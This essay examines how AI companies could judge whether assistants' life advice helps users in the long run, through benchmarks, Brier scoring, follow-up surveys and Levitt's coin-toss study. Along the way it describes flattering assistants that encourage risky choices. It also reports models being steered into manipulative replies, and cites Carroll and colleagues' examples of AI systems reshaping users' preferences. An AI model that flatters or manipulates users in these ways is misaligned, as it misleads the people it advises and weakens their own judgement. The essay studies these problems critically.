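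Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulation may not suit long processes with many stages. *E2SIM* (2026) addresses this by simulating everyday life over long periods, with characters whose goals, plans and knowledge change in response to events. Such a simulation could represent how a slow first month changes what Ruth does in the second, but its story about her business can be coherent without being an accurate forecast.

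Recorded outcomes provide a firmer basis for a simulator. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) builds one from an earlier trial that encouraged people to exercise. The data include the number of steps people took in the four hours after each point when the app could make a suggestion. The paper uses the simulator to compare ways of choosing suggestions before trying them in a new trial. An AI company could do the same for debt advice if it had followed users with debts for a few years. The simulator would let the company reuse that study many times, but the company would still need the study.

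*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses "hindsight" to mean what a model can learn from the user's next message, rather than from a late outcome. The method shows the model that message and recalculates how likely each word of its original reply would have been. It then makes the words that became less likely rarer in future replies. If someone asks for a yes or no and has to repeat the request after a longer answer, the model learns to leave out the extra words. Training on 14,000 real conversations improved several models' scores on instruction-following tests. Ruth's next message, however, would probably have been a request for a launch plan.

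### Experts who predict long-term benefit

Another approach is to ask experienced people which advice would do the most good. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 teachers, coaches, counsellors, personal trainers and human resources staff for *When AI Gives Advice*, a study presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. The researchers call these participants experts but admit that the word may not strictly apply.

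The raters read requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each, they compared the most popular comment, another highly rated comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They scored each reply on six statements, covering qualities such as clarity, warmth and likely effectiveness, and ranked the four from best to worst. Then they ranked them again by long-term benefit, with instructions to think about each reply's longer-term impact and to imagine that the poster would "follow this advice consistently over the next few months."

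Both AI models ranked clearly above the Reddit comments, and their lead was larger for long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equal overall. Raters found GPT-4o slightly more inclined to please the person than to give objective guidance, but they still ranked it somewhat higher than GPT-5 for long-term benefit. That difference was not statistically significant.

In a second study, 49 similar raters compared edited versions of the advice. They chose AI-edited human comments as best overall, but AI-edited GPT-4o replies as best for long-term benefit. Because their choice changed with the question, they seem to have done more than repeat their first impression. Length may also have influenced them, since AI editing increased the average human comment from 113 words to 317.

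People who are asked about the long term consider consequences, but they still don't know what those consequences will be. Raters also had to assume that the person followed the advice for months, which removes much of the difficulty with self-discipline. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived quality, not what people did or how they fared. The UK trial of GPT-4o's advice detected no gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies, although most people said they had followed the advice. The trial covered different problems and a shorter period, so the two studies' results do not conflict, but they show why a company should not treat a high ranking for long-term benefit as evidence of the benefit itself.

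Better-qualified experts would presumably be more accurate on questions that knowledge can answer, such as whether a repayment plan will cost more in interest. On other questions, they are missing the same facts everyone else is. A retired restaurant owner could have warned Ruth that many customers try a new meal service only once, but could not have known whether families in her town would reorder.

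### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Expert judgement is also expensive. The research organisation Ought worked on this problem with researchers at Oxford several years before ChatGPT. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that a careful judgement might take five hours of research, so a large set of them would cost too much. They planned to collect a few slow judgements and many quick ones, then train a model to predict what a person would conclude after thinking longer.

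Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) describe the attempt in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people estimated which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they could search the web while judging whether political statements were true. Each person gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds, depending on the task, and could revise it twice over the following minutes.

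People often answered 50% when they had to be quick, and moved away from 50% when they had more time. But the data were not good enough to test the idea properly. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, though by less than the researchers had expected. Real differences between people were also hard to tell from noise, so a model could not learn much about one person from others who seemed similar.

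The project would have been limited even with better data. More thinking time helps when the answer depends on arithmetic or published facts, as it did in both tasks, but a slow judgement of a conversation about quitting a job is still made before anything has happened. With a model that predicted that judgement perfectly, a company would have a cheap expert opinion that it could use to catch flattery, but it would not know how people's lives went.

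### What AI judges miss

Companies now often use AI models to judge replies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reported in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that these models can miss the improvements users asked for.

Researchers took AI replies that contained a problem and had a model write two revisions of each, one with the user's feedback and one without. In real conversations, a large model fixed 89% of the problems with feedback and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without. For the cases where only the revision written with feedback fixed the problem, the researchers asked a stronger AI model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

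The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing. The figures for real conversations are also uncertain because an AI model decided whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. Agreement was much better on replies in which the researchers had inserted errors. With those replies, the judge chose the corrected version in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one.

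Another test suggests that this happens because a model is worse at recognising a corrected reply when it could not have fixed the error itself. When the large model acted as the judge, it was right 88% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback.

This is a strong argument against replacing users with AI judges, since users know things that a judge can't see in the text. The problem is probably greater for personal advice than these figures indicate, because the researchers removed feedback that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Much of what makes advice good or bad for someone is similarly specific to that person. An AI judge can also miss a quality that matters, as Anthropic's reward model did when it neither favoured nor avoided replies that took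 over a user's judgement. User feedback is also limited, because users in these conversations could report only what they had already noticed.

### Benchmarks of user well-being

Several groups have built standard tests of whether AI models protect their users' well-being. For one of these, HumaneBench, Building Humane Technology gave 15 widely used models 800 prompts on topics such as body image, unhealthy attachment and strained relationships. Rumage (2025), writing for the technology site Built In, reports that most models behaved safely by default but users could easily steer them into manipulative or harmful replies. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, only four models kept their safeguards under pressure.

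MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* presents ImpactBench, an open platform that scores models against well-being criteria defined by experts. Anyone can trace a score back to the transcripts behind it. In October 2025, the lab brought together 80 experts to write test scenarios about reasoning, learning, and emotional and social life, and to describe appropriate and inappropriate model behaviour.

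These benchmarks score an assistant's conduct, not what happens to the user afterwards. A test could check whether Ruth's assistant asked about her savings, mentioned the risk of failure or suggested talking to someone who had run a food business. Her assistant did none of this, so the test could have identified a bad conversation on the first day. Such tests are quick and repeatable, and they don't depend on whether the user enjoyed the reply. A company has no reason to wait for outcomes when an assistant's conduct is clearly harmful, such as encouraging an eating disorder.

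But an assistant can meet every criterion and still recommend the worse option, or its advice may help some people and harm others, as seems to have happened in the Kenyan business trial. Like any other early signal, the criteria are only predictions about what helps people until someone validates them against later outcomes.

*The measurement problem we can't ignore*, an article by HumaneBench's developer, accepts part of this criticism. It describes HumaneBench as a single-turn test (one message and one reply) and says that questions such as whether a model fosters dependence require methods that follow people over time. The article also mentions a discussion about using simulated users to imitate a year with an AI. Such a test would be only as realistic as its simulated users.

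### Scoring the forecasts inside advice

Most advice contains forecasts. Telling a user who wants to start a business to "go for it" implies that the business will probably work. A company could have its assistant state such forecasts as probabilities and later compare them with what happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Evans and colleagues scored their participants' probabilities in the same way. Suppose the encouraging assistant had given Ruth's business an 80% chance of lasting two years, and a more cautious one had given it 30%. The business closed after 14 months, so the outcome is 0. The scores are

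encouraging: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

cautious: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

An assistant that answered 50% to everything would always score 0.25. One result proves little, because if the business had survived, the encouraging forecast would have scored 0.04 and the cautious one 0.49. Over many forecasts, however, honesty wins. If the true chance is *p* and the assistant says *q*, its average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

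The first part reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only if *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 30%, saying 80% to please the user adds an average of 0.25 to the score.

A forecaster also needs to tell cases apart. Suppose 30 of 100 new businesses survive. One assistant gives every founder a 30% chance. Another gives half of them a 50% chance, and 25 of those businesses survive. It gives the other half a 10% chance, and 5 survive. Both assistants are calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as they predict. But the second has a better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21, because founders learn more about their own chances from its forecasts.

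Scoring forecasts is easier than measuring the value of advice because it requires knowing only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. The company also doesn't have to wait two years for the first results. For example, Ruth's assistant could have forecast how many of her first twenty customers would order again within two months.

The company can test some forecasts on past events instead of waiting. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of recorded events to AI agents and compares the agents' commitments with how things turned out. A similar test could cover interest rates or rents, provided the model had not already learned the answers in training. This works for events that the advice cannot influence, but a recording cannot show what Ruth would have done after a different reply.

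To give good advice, an assistant needs forecasts accurate enough to put the options in the right order. In the earlier calculation, raising Ruth's chance of success from 30% to 50% changed the value of resigning from a loss of $6,500 to a gain of $12,500. An assistant that makes errors this large will sometimes recommend the right choice by luck, but not reliably.

Even an assistant that forecasts accurately may give bad recommendations. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on questions with a penalty for wrong answers. The models often scored much lower than they would have if they had acted on their own stated confidence, and the shortfall grew as the penalty rose. An assistant could similarly tell Ruth that she had a 30% chance and then encourage her anyway.

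The recommendation also depends on what the person wants. If the chance of success is 30%, someone with a year's income in savings who has always wanted to run a kitchen might sensibly try, while someone supporting two children might not. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues for training models to give calibrated probabilities and applying preferences afterwards, so that the same forecast can serve people with different aims. A Brier score can assess the probability, but not how well the assistant understood the person's aims.

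Some of the most important forecasts are never scored because they concern the option the person didn't take. To compare resigning with staying, an assistant has to predict how both would go, but Ruth can only do one. If an assistant were accurate about businesses but far too pessimistic about ordinary jobs, the error would not show up among the people who resigned. The company could score forecasts about jobs on people who stayed, but they may differ from those who left. The company would also have to choose the forecasting questions, because an assistant that chose its own could improve its average score by predicting things that are nearly certain.

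Finally, the Brier score does not account for the stakes. In the earlier wiring example, a check has a 1% chance of averting a fire and is worth its price if that chance is above 0.2%. An assistant that put the chance at 0.1% would advise owners to skip the check. This error would raise its average Brier score by only (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081, but the advice would cost owners an average of $400 each.

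## Can a company ask users months later whether the advice was good?

Asking a homeowner is the simplest way to learn whether they had the wiring checked and whether the house has caught fire since. AI companies are well placed to ask because they can reach their users and already have the conversations containing the advice. Asking has also become cheap. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked with tens of thousands of Claude users in 70 languages during one week in December.

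Anthropic has also gone back to some of its users months later. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) relates the well-being of about 2,000 Claude users to the way they use AI. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 people in March, followed up with 624 of them in September and matched their answers to usage data. Well-being was more closely related to how deliberately people used AI than to how much they used it, though contented people may simply be more deliberate users. The survey covered life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, not any particular piece of advice, so finding out whether advice was good would take a different kind of study.

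### A follow-up at three and twelve months

Suppose a company wants to compare two versions of its assistant, one quick to encourage people and one inclined to suggest a trial first. It invites a sample of users to take part. When one of them brings a decision to the assistant, the company randomly picks which version answers. Before seeing the reply, the user records the decision, which way they are leaning and what would count as success. The company asks what they did and how it has gone after three months and again after twelve. It then compares the two groups, including the people who ignored the advice.

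The company should ask for consent before the assistant replies. If it asked afterwards, people whom the assistant had just flattered might agree more readily, and the two groups would no longer be alike. For the same reason, the software that picks out conversations about decisions should use only what the user wrote before the reply. The surveys should ask about events before asking about the advice, so that people's opinion of the assistant doesn't affect their account of what happened.

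Ruth and Dana might have answered like this:

| When | Question | Ruth (encouraged) | Dana (advised to test first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | What would count as success? | Earning my old salary within two years | The same |
| 3 months | What did you do? | Resigned and opened the business | Sold dinners at weekends, then stopped |
| 3 months | Was the advice good? | Yes, very | I suppose so |
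| 12 months | How much of your $40,000 is left? | $9,000 | All of it |
| 12 months | Was the advice good? | Yes, though sales are slow | I hardly remember it |

The encouraging version does better both times on the question about the advice. The answers about savings show the problem at twelve months, two months before Ruth's business closes. The same pattern across thousands of users would be strong evidence, though one pair proves nothing.

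### Hinge's question about the date

The dating app Hinge launched a simpler follow-up called "We Met" in October 2018. Hinge's *What is We Met* explains that a few days after two users exchange phone numbers, the app asks whether they went on a date and whether the other person is the type they would like to see again. The answers influence whom it recommends next. In VentureBeat's *Hinge now wants to know how your date went*, founder Justin McLeod calls it "kind of crazy" that dating apps lose track of people once they match, when most matches never lead to a date. CNN (2018) reports that Hinge also wanted to identify users who stood people up or behaved badly.

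An AI company could copy several features of this. Hinge asks a short question after an event that suggests a date is about to happen. It doesn't show the answer to the other person, and anyone who hasn't yet been on the date can report it later. An assistant could time its question by what the user has told it, such as the day a job offer expires.

"We Met" is weaker as a measure of benefit. Engadget (2018) reports Hinge's claim that in early tests 90% of members called their first dates great and 72% wanted a second. Hinge was promoting a new feature with those figures, and if nine in ten people give the top answer, it is hard to tell a good recommendation from a better one. Hinge also asks only a few days after the first date, which is early for an app marketed to people looking for long-term relationships.

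### The effect of following the advice

Because chance decides who gets which version, a follow-up study can also show what the advice did for the people who acted on it.

Suppose that 30% of people who get the encouraging version try out their plan on a small scale before committing to it, compared with 40% of those who get the cautious version. A year later, the cautious group is better off by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. If the choice of version matters only because it leads some people to run a trial, and puts nobody off running one, then 90% of users would have done the same thing with either version. They contribute nothing to the difference, so all of it must come from the other 10%:

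effect of running a trial = difference in outcomes / difference in adherence = 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3 standard deviations.

Economists call this ratio a Wald estimate. It applies only to people whose decision to run a trial depended on which version they got, and may be wrong for those who would have run one anyway or would never have run one. A company deciding which version to launch needs the 0.03, which is the average gain over all users. It can use the 0.3 to judge whether the cautious advice was good for the people who took it.

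Dividing by a small number magnifies errors as well as effects. The earlier sample-size formula requires about 17,000 answers per version for a difference of 0.03. Even with that many, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

The assumption that the versions differ in only one effect could also easily be wrong. Suppose the cautious version also persuades people to keep some savings in reserve, which makes the average user 0.01 standard deviations better off. The trials then account for only 0.02 of the difference, and their true effect is 0.2. Conversations differ in many ways, so a company should expect such problems.

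### Life decisions by coin toss

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) used coin tosses to study some of the decisions people now take to chatbots. A coin is easier to study than an assistant because it gives no reasons or comfort. In January 2013, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people who could not make up their minds. They chose a question, consented to take part, reported how happy they were and how likely they were to make the change they were considering, and then tossed a virtual coin. The site encouraged them to follow the result within two months and sent them surveys two and six months after the toss.

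Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses. The most popular of the listed questions was whether to quit a job, with 2,186 tosses. Ruth's question, whether to start a business, had 893. Levitt had outsiders rate the importance of each kind of decision, then used the same sort of ratio as above to estimate the effect of making a change.

| | Important decisions | Less important decisions |
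|---|---|---|
| Examples | Quitting a job, ending a relationship | Starting a diet, getting a tattoo |
| Increase in people making the change if the coin favoured it (at 6 months) | 11 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Effect of the change on happiness at 2 months, on a ten-point scale | +0.6, not significant | −0.1, not significant |
| Effect on happiness at 6 months | +2.2 | −0.1, not significant |
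| Effect on believing the decision was correct at 2 months, from 0 to 1 | +0.46 | +0.29 |

For important decisions, people who made a change because of the coin toss were much happier six months later. Levitt infers that people torn over a major decision may be too cautious. A study that stopped at two months would have found no clear effect on happiness.

The results for less important decisions show why the coin was necessary. Six months later, people who had made one of these changes were 0.19 points happier than people who had not, a statistically significant gap. The ratio showed no benefit from changing, so the gap probably reflects the kind of person who makes changes.

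The large effect for important decisions is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. For quitting a job, where the coin shifted only 7% of decisions, the estimate is 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale where the average answer was about 7. For moving home, the coin had almost no influence in the first two months, and the estimate was an absurd 56 points, with a standard error of 451. The estimate for starting a business was too imprecise to show whether Ruth or Dana got the better advice.

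The participants were also unusual. Most had come through media connected with *Freakonomics*, they tended to be young, male and highly educated, and all were willing to use a coin toss to help make a personal decision. Many users of an AI assistant are less evenly torn between their options than these participants were, so a push towards change could turn out quite differently for them.

### Who answers, and what they remember

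Levitt's study also shows that some participants are more likely than others to answer follow-up surveys. About 30% named a friend or relative who could answer questions about them. Of these participants, 77% completed at least one survey, compared with 58% of those who named nobody. Counting answers from friends and relatives raised the 77% to 84%. Completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six months, partly because the study ended before 3,655 people were due their second survey.

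The friends could also report on people who had stopped answering. For important decisions, participants who had followed the coin were 7 percentage points more likely to complete the six-month survey than those who had not. Levitt estimates that this accounts for 25% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence at six months. Happier people were also more likely to answer, but this was about equally true whether or not the coin had favoured a change, so there was no clear sign that it distorted the ratio. However, the check used groups of only 100 to 150 people and could have missed a ten-point difference.

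Unlike a coin, an assistant can bias a follow-up survey by affecting how people feel about answering it. Suppose two versions are equally good, and each leaves half its users 0.5 standard deviations above average and half 0.5 below. Everyone has a 40% chance of answering, except that the disappointed users of the encouraging version are embarrassed and have a 30% chance. Among people who answer, that version appears 0.07 standard deviations better, more than twice the difference in the earlier example. In the year-long Character.AI study, nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, so a bias of this kind could be substantial. A company could reduce it by randomly choosing a few hundred users who didn't answer and trying hard to reach them, with a phone call and a payment.

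The company has a transcript of exactly what the assistant wrote, so it depends less on users' memories. But people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they foresaw it, so the company also needs to record users' expectations beforehand. Levitt's surveys reminded people which question they had asked but not how the coin had landed, and, according to an earlier version of the paper (Levitt, 2016), asked whether they remembered the result. A company could likewise ask users what they recall of the advice before showing it to them, to find out how many credit the assistant with something it never recommended. Even users who remembered the advice perfectly would tend to judge it by its outcome.

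People's actions are easier to check. For important decisions, participants and their friends agreed about 90% of the time on whether the change had happened. At two months, 61% of participants in these pairs said they had followed the coin, compared with 57% based on their friends' answers. The gap had disappeared by six months.

Asking a friend is harder when the decision is private. Someone considering a divorce may not want anyone to know, and a message asking how it went could appear on a phone the couple shares. The company also has to keep a person's identity, conversation and later circumstances linked for a year, and a thief, a court or an advertiser could want that record. Wording notifications neutrally, storing the data separately and deleting it after the last survey would reduce these risks. People with the most sensitive problems would still be the most likely to decline, so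 the company would learn least about them.

### Answers about a retired assistant

By the time users answer, the assistant will have changed. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it a year earlier. At that pace, a user surveyed after twelve months would be rating advice from a version five updates old.

The comparison is still valid, because each person received the advice on a particular day and both groups get the same later versions of the assistant. But the result arrives too late to help the company choose between the two versions it compared.

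The company can still learn which kinds of advice work. It could label the old replies by what they recommended, such as a step the user could reverse, and check whether model versions that gave more of each kind led to better outcomes. It could then ask its current model the old questions and see which kind of advice it gives. This assumes that advice that helped last year's users will help this year's, which is more plausible for advice about debt than for advice about a job market that AI is changing.

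### When advice changes what a person wants

Asking users months later assumes that they can judge whether their lives went better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. The assistant has learned from training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her new habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied. A survey at twelve months would record a success, even though Alice would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

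To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let a person's way of scoring events change over time. They write *R*_θ for the scores that someone gives in state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it −100. One exposure turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure +100. Suppose that the system does this twelve times, and that leaving the original Bob alone would score 0. The total depends on whose scores count:

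| Whose preferences count | Formula | Total for twelve exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Σ *R*_θ₀ | −1,200 |
| Bob's at each moment | Σ *R*_θₜ | +1,000 |
| Bob's at the end | Σ *R*_θ_H | +1,200 |

Asking users a year later whether the advice was good applies the standard in the last row. Carroll and colleagues warn that this standard gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, because it ignores their earlier preferences. The thumbs-up ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and still held them suggest that the problem already exists.

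Relying on the earlier self is also risky. If a therapy chatbot learns what a man named Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them. In a third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would keep him writing.

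The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable, either. The numbers in Bob's case would be the same for a heavy drinker who resents every mention of sobriety but is grateful a year later, yet most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals accepts an AI's conduct only if every self the person could become would judge it at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case and many others rules out everything except doing nothing.

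A company can at least find out whether its product influenced users' goals by randomly assigning users to one of two versions and recording their goals at the start and again after a year. If goals shift further in one group than in the other, the difference between the versions caused the extra shift. Someone must still judge whether that shift was good.

### Choices that nobody can judge in advance

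The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some decisions even an ideally informed adviser would face this problem. Her main example is having a first child. Before the birth, people can't know what being a parent will be like, and the experience may change what they care about most. A parent who is later glad of the choice is therefore judging it by preferences that parenthood may have changed, and someone who chose not to have children may be equally glad. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

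In Levitt's experiment, 415 people tossed a coin over whether to have a child. Six months later, hardly any could have had a baby as a result, so their happiness at that point isn't evidence about life as a parent. Waiting several years would solve that problem but not the one Paul raises.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that lists of preferences and numerical utilities poorly distinguish lasting values from passing wants. They call for "thick" models of value, which give values and norms enough structure for an AI system to tell lasting values from passing wants and to reason about how a value applies in a new situation.

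In a follow-up study, this would mean asking Ruth why she wants the business as well as whether she wants it. Perhaps she cares about working for herself and keeping her family secure. If she later gives up on dinners but still holds both values, the company can ask how well her choice served those values, which is more informative than asking whether she got what she originally wanted. But values can also change, and an assistant that helps a user put them into words may influence the wording.

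### Three standards and the charge of paternalism

A company could therefore judge advice by what users say about it later, by their well-being, or by the goals they stated beforehand. Levitt's results show that the choice matters. For less important decisions, making a change persuaded people that they had decided correctly but made them no happier. Across all decisions, the correlation between happiness and believing the decision correct was only 0.18. Even the answers to two similar questions, whether people thought they had made the correct decision and whether they would make it again with perfect foresight, had a correlation of just 0.28.

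Judging advice by whether users later endorse it respects their authority over their own lives and draws on what they know that no questionnaire covers. It is also the easiest standard for a persuasive assistant to meet. Well-being is harder to produce by persuasion, but it leaves out much of what people value. A daughter who moves home to care for her father may be less happy yet certain she was right. The assistant cannot influence goals that the user writes down before the reply, but those goals may rest on ignorance, and sometimes the best advice is to give them up.

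For ordinary decisions about debt, study or a job search, users' stated goals seem to be the best main standard, and users should be able to revise them and explain why. A revision prompted by new facts, such as a medical diagnosis, counts for more than one that merely repeats the assistant's arguments. A company could require a new version of the assistant to do better on stated goals without doing clearly worse on well-being or later endorsement. This is a looser form of the test that Carroll and colleagues found too strict, because it considers only the user's actual earlier and later selves instead of every possible self. This test would be little help in judging advice about whether to have a child.

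An obvious objection is that it would be paternalistic for a company to conclude from Ruth's bank balance that the advice was not good when she says it was. This worry is serious because a company serving a billion people could impose its own idea of a good life on more people than any adviser before it. OpenAI tries to avoid this by having ChatGPT help with personal challenges through "guiding—not deciding".

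Guidance still influences decisions, however. An assistant has to raise some considerations before others, and Ruth might have kept her job if hers had first asked about her savings. A company also has to choose between versions, and choosing by hearts or return visits imposes a standard on users too, one that most never agreed to. Judging advice by the goals users set for themselves imposes less on them.

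Asking users months later can also help a company correct its own paternalism. If Levitt is right about people who are torn over a major decision, advising them to wait makes many of them less happy. A developer may assume this advice is at least harmless because caution looks responsible, and grading the replies for prudence would not test that assumption.

None of this justifies overriding a user. A company can learn that most people in Ruth's position regret resigning, have the assistant tell her so, and leave the decision to her. The objection is much stronger if the assistant hides an option from her or steers her without her knowledge because the average user did better that way.

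### What a company would gain

The expense of such surveys is a minor obstacle. Paying 34,000 people $10 for each of two surveys would cost $680,000. The delay is a bigger obstacle, because a competitor that relies on immediate ratings can release several new versions while the company waits for its first twelve-month answers.

In return, the company mostly gains knowledge. One good study would show which early signals are reliable, and the company could use that in many later decisions. The company might also discover a harm before journalists or regulators did. But advice is a credence good, so customers can't easily tell whether an assistant that claims better outcomes delivers them. They would have more reason to believe the claim if outside researchers ran the study or had full access to the data. Competitors could then learn from the published results without paying for the study, which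 gives each company a reason to wait for another to run one first.

A company might learn that its most popular version leaves people worse off, and then have to choose between losing subscribers and keeping a record that plaintiffs could use against it. Deciding whether to ask is easier for Hinge, because a user's answer about one date helps it recommend the next person to that user, whereas Ruth's answer comes too late to help her.

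The follow-up could still be useful to the person who answers it. A message asking whether Dana has run her weekend trial may prompt her to do it, and she can ask for help if the plan has gone wrong. The message may also bring back a user who had left, which gives the company a commercial reason to send it. That reason could corrupt the study, because a product team with a target for daily users would want to send more of these messages to the people most likely to resume chatting. The company should judge the surveys by how many people answer and what they say, and ignore how many start a new conversation.

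OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes people coming to ChatGPT to decide what to buy, where to go and which option to choose, and argues that relevant adverts are valuable when someone is close to a decision. Advertisers benefit when a person acts, whether or not the person is glad a year later. If a company kept a list of users' pending decisions so that it could ask how they turned out, the list would be just as useful for selling to those users. Users would have good reason to refuse consent to the follow-up unless the company kept the two uses strictly separate.

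### OpenAI's promise since April 2025

OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, and that August it wrote that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It did not name a measure, a period or a result either time.

OpenAI has since published much related research. *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025) is a very large study of who uses the product and for what. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test of how models respond in realistic conversations about mental health, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Neither tracks what happened to people after the conversations.

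OpenAI's *LifeVal*, from November 2026, is closer to everyday life. It tests how well AI helps people complete tasks such as finding childcare, managing their finances and dealing with government paperwork. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), the benchmark has 169 tasks, on which GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80.6%. OpenAI had already used it for a year to track its models and decide what to improve. The announcement did not include the full list of tasks or the scoring method, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores. As with other measures of finished tasks, a well-completed nursery application would get full marks even if the nursery turned out to be wrong for the child.

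None of these publications explains how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction or how heavily it weighs it. The company may do both privately, and it has commercial reasons not to reveal how it trains its models. But it could disclose, without revealing anything about training, how long after a conversation it asks users, what it asks and what share of them answer. The wording of the promise also matters, because Alice's assistant did achieve long-term satisfaction.
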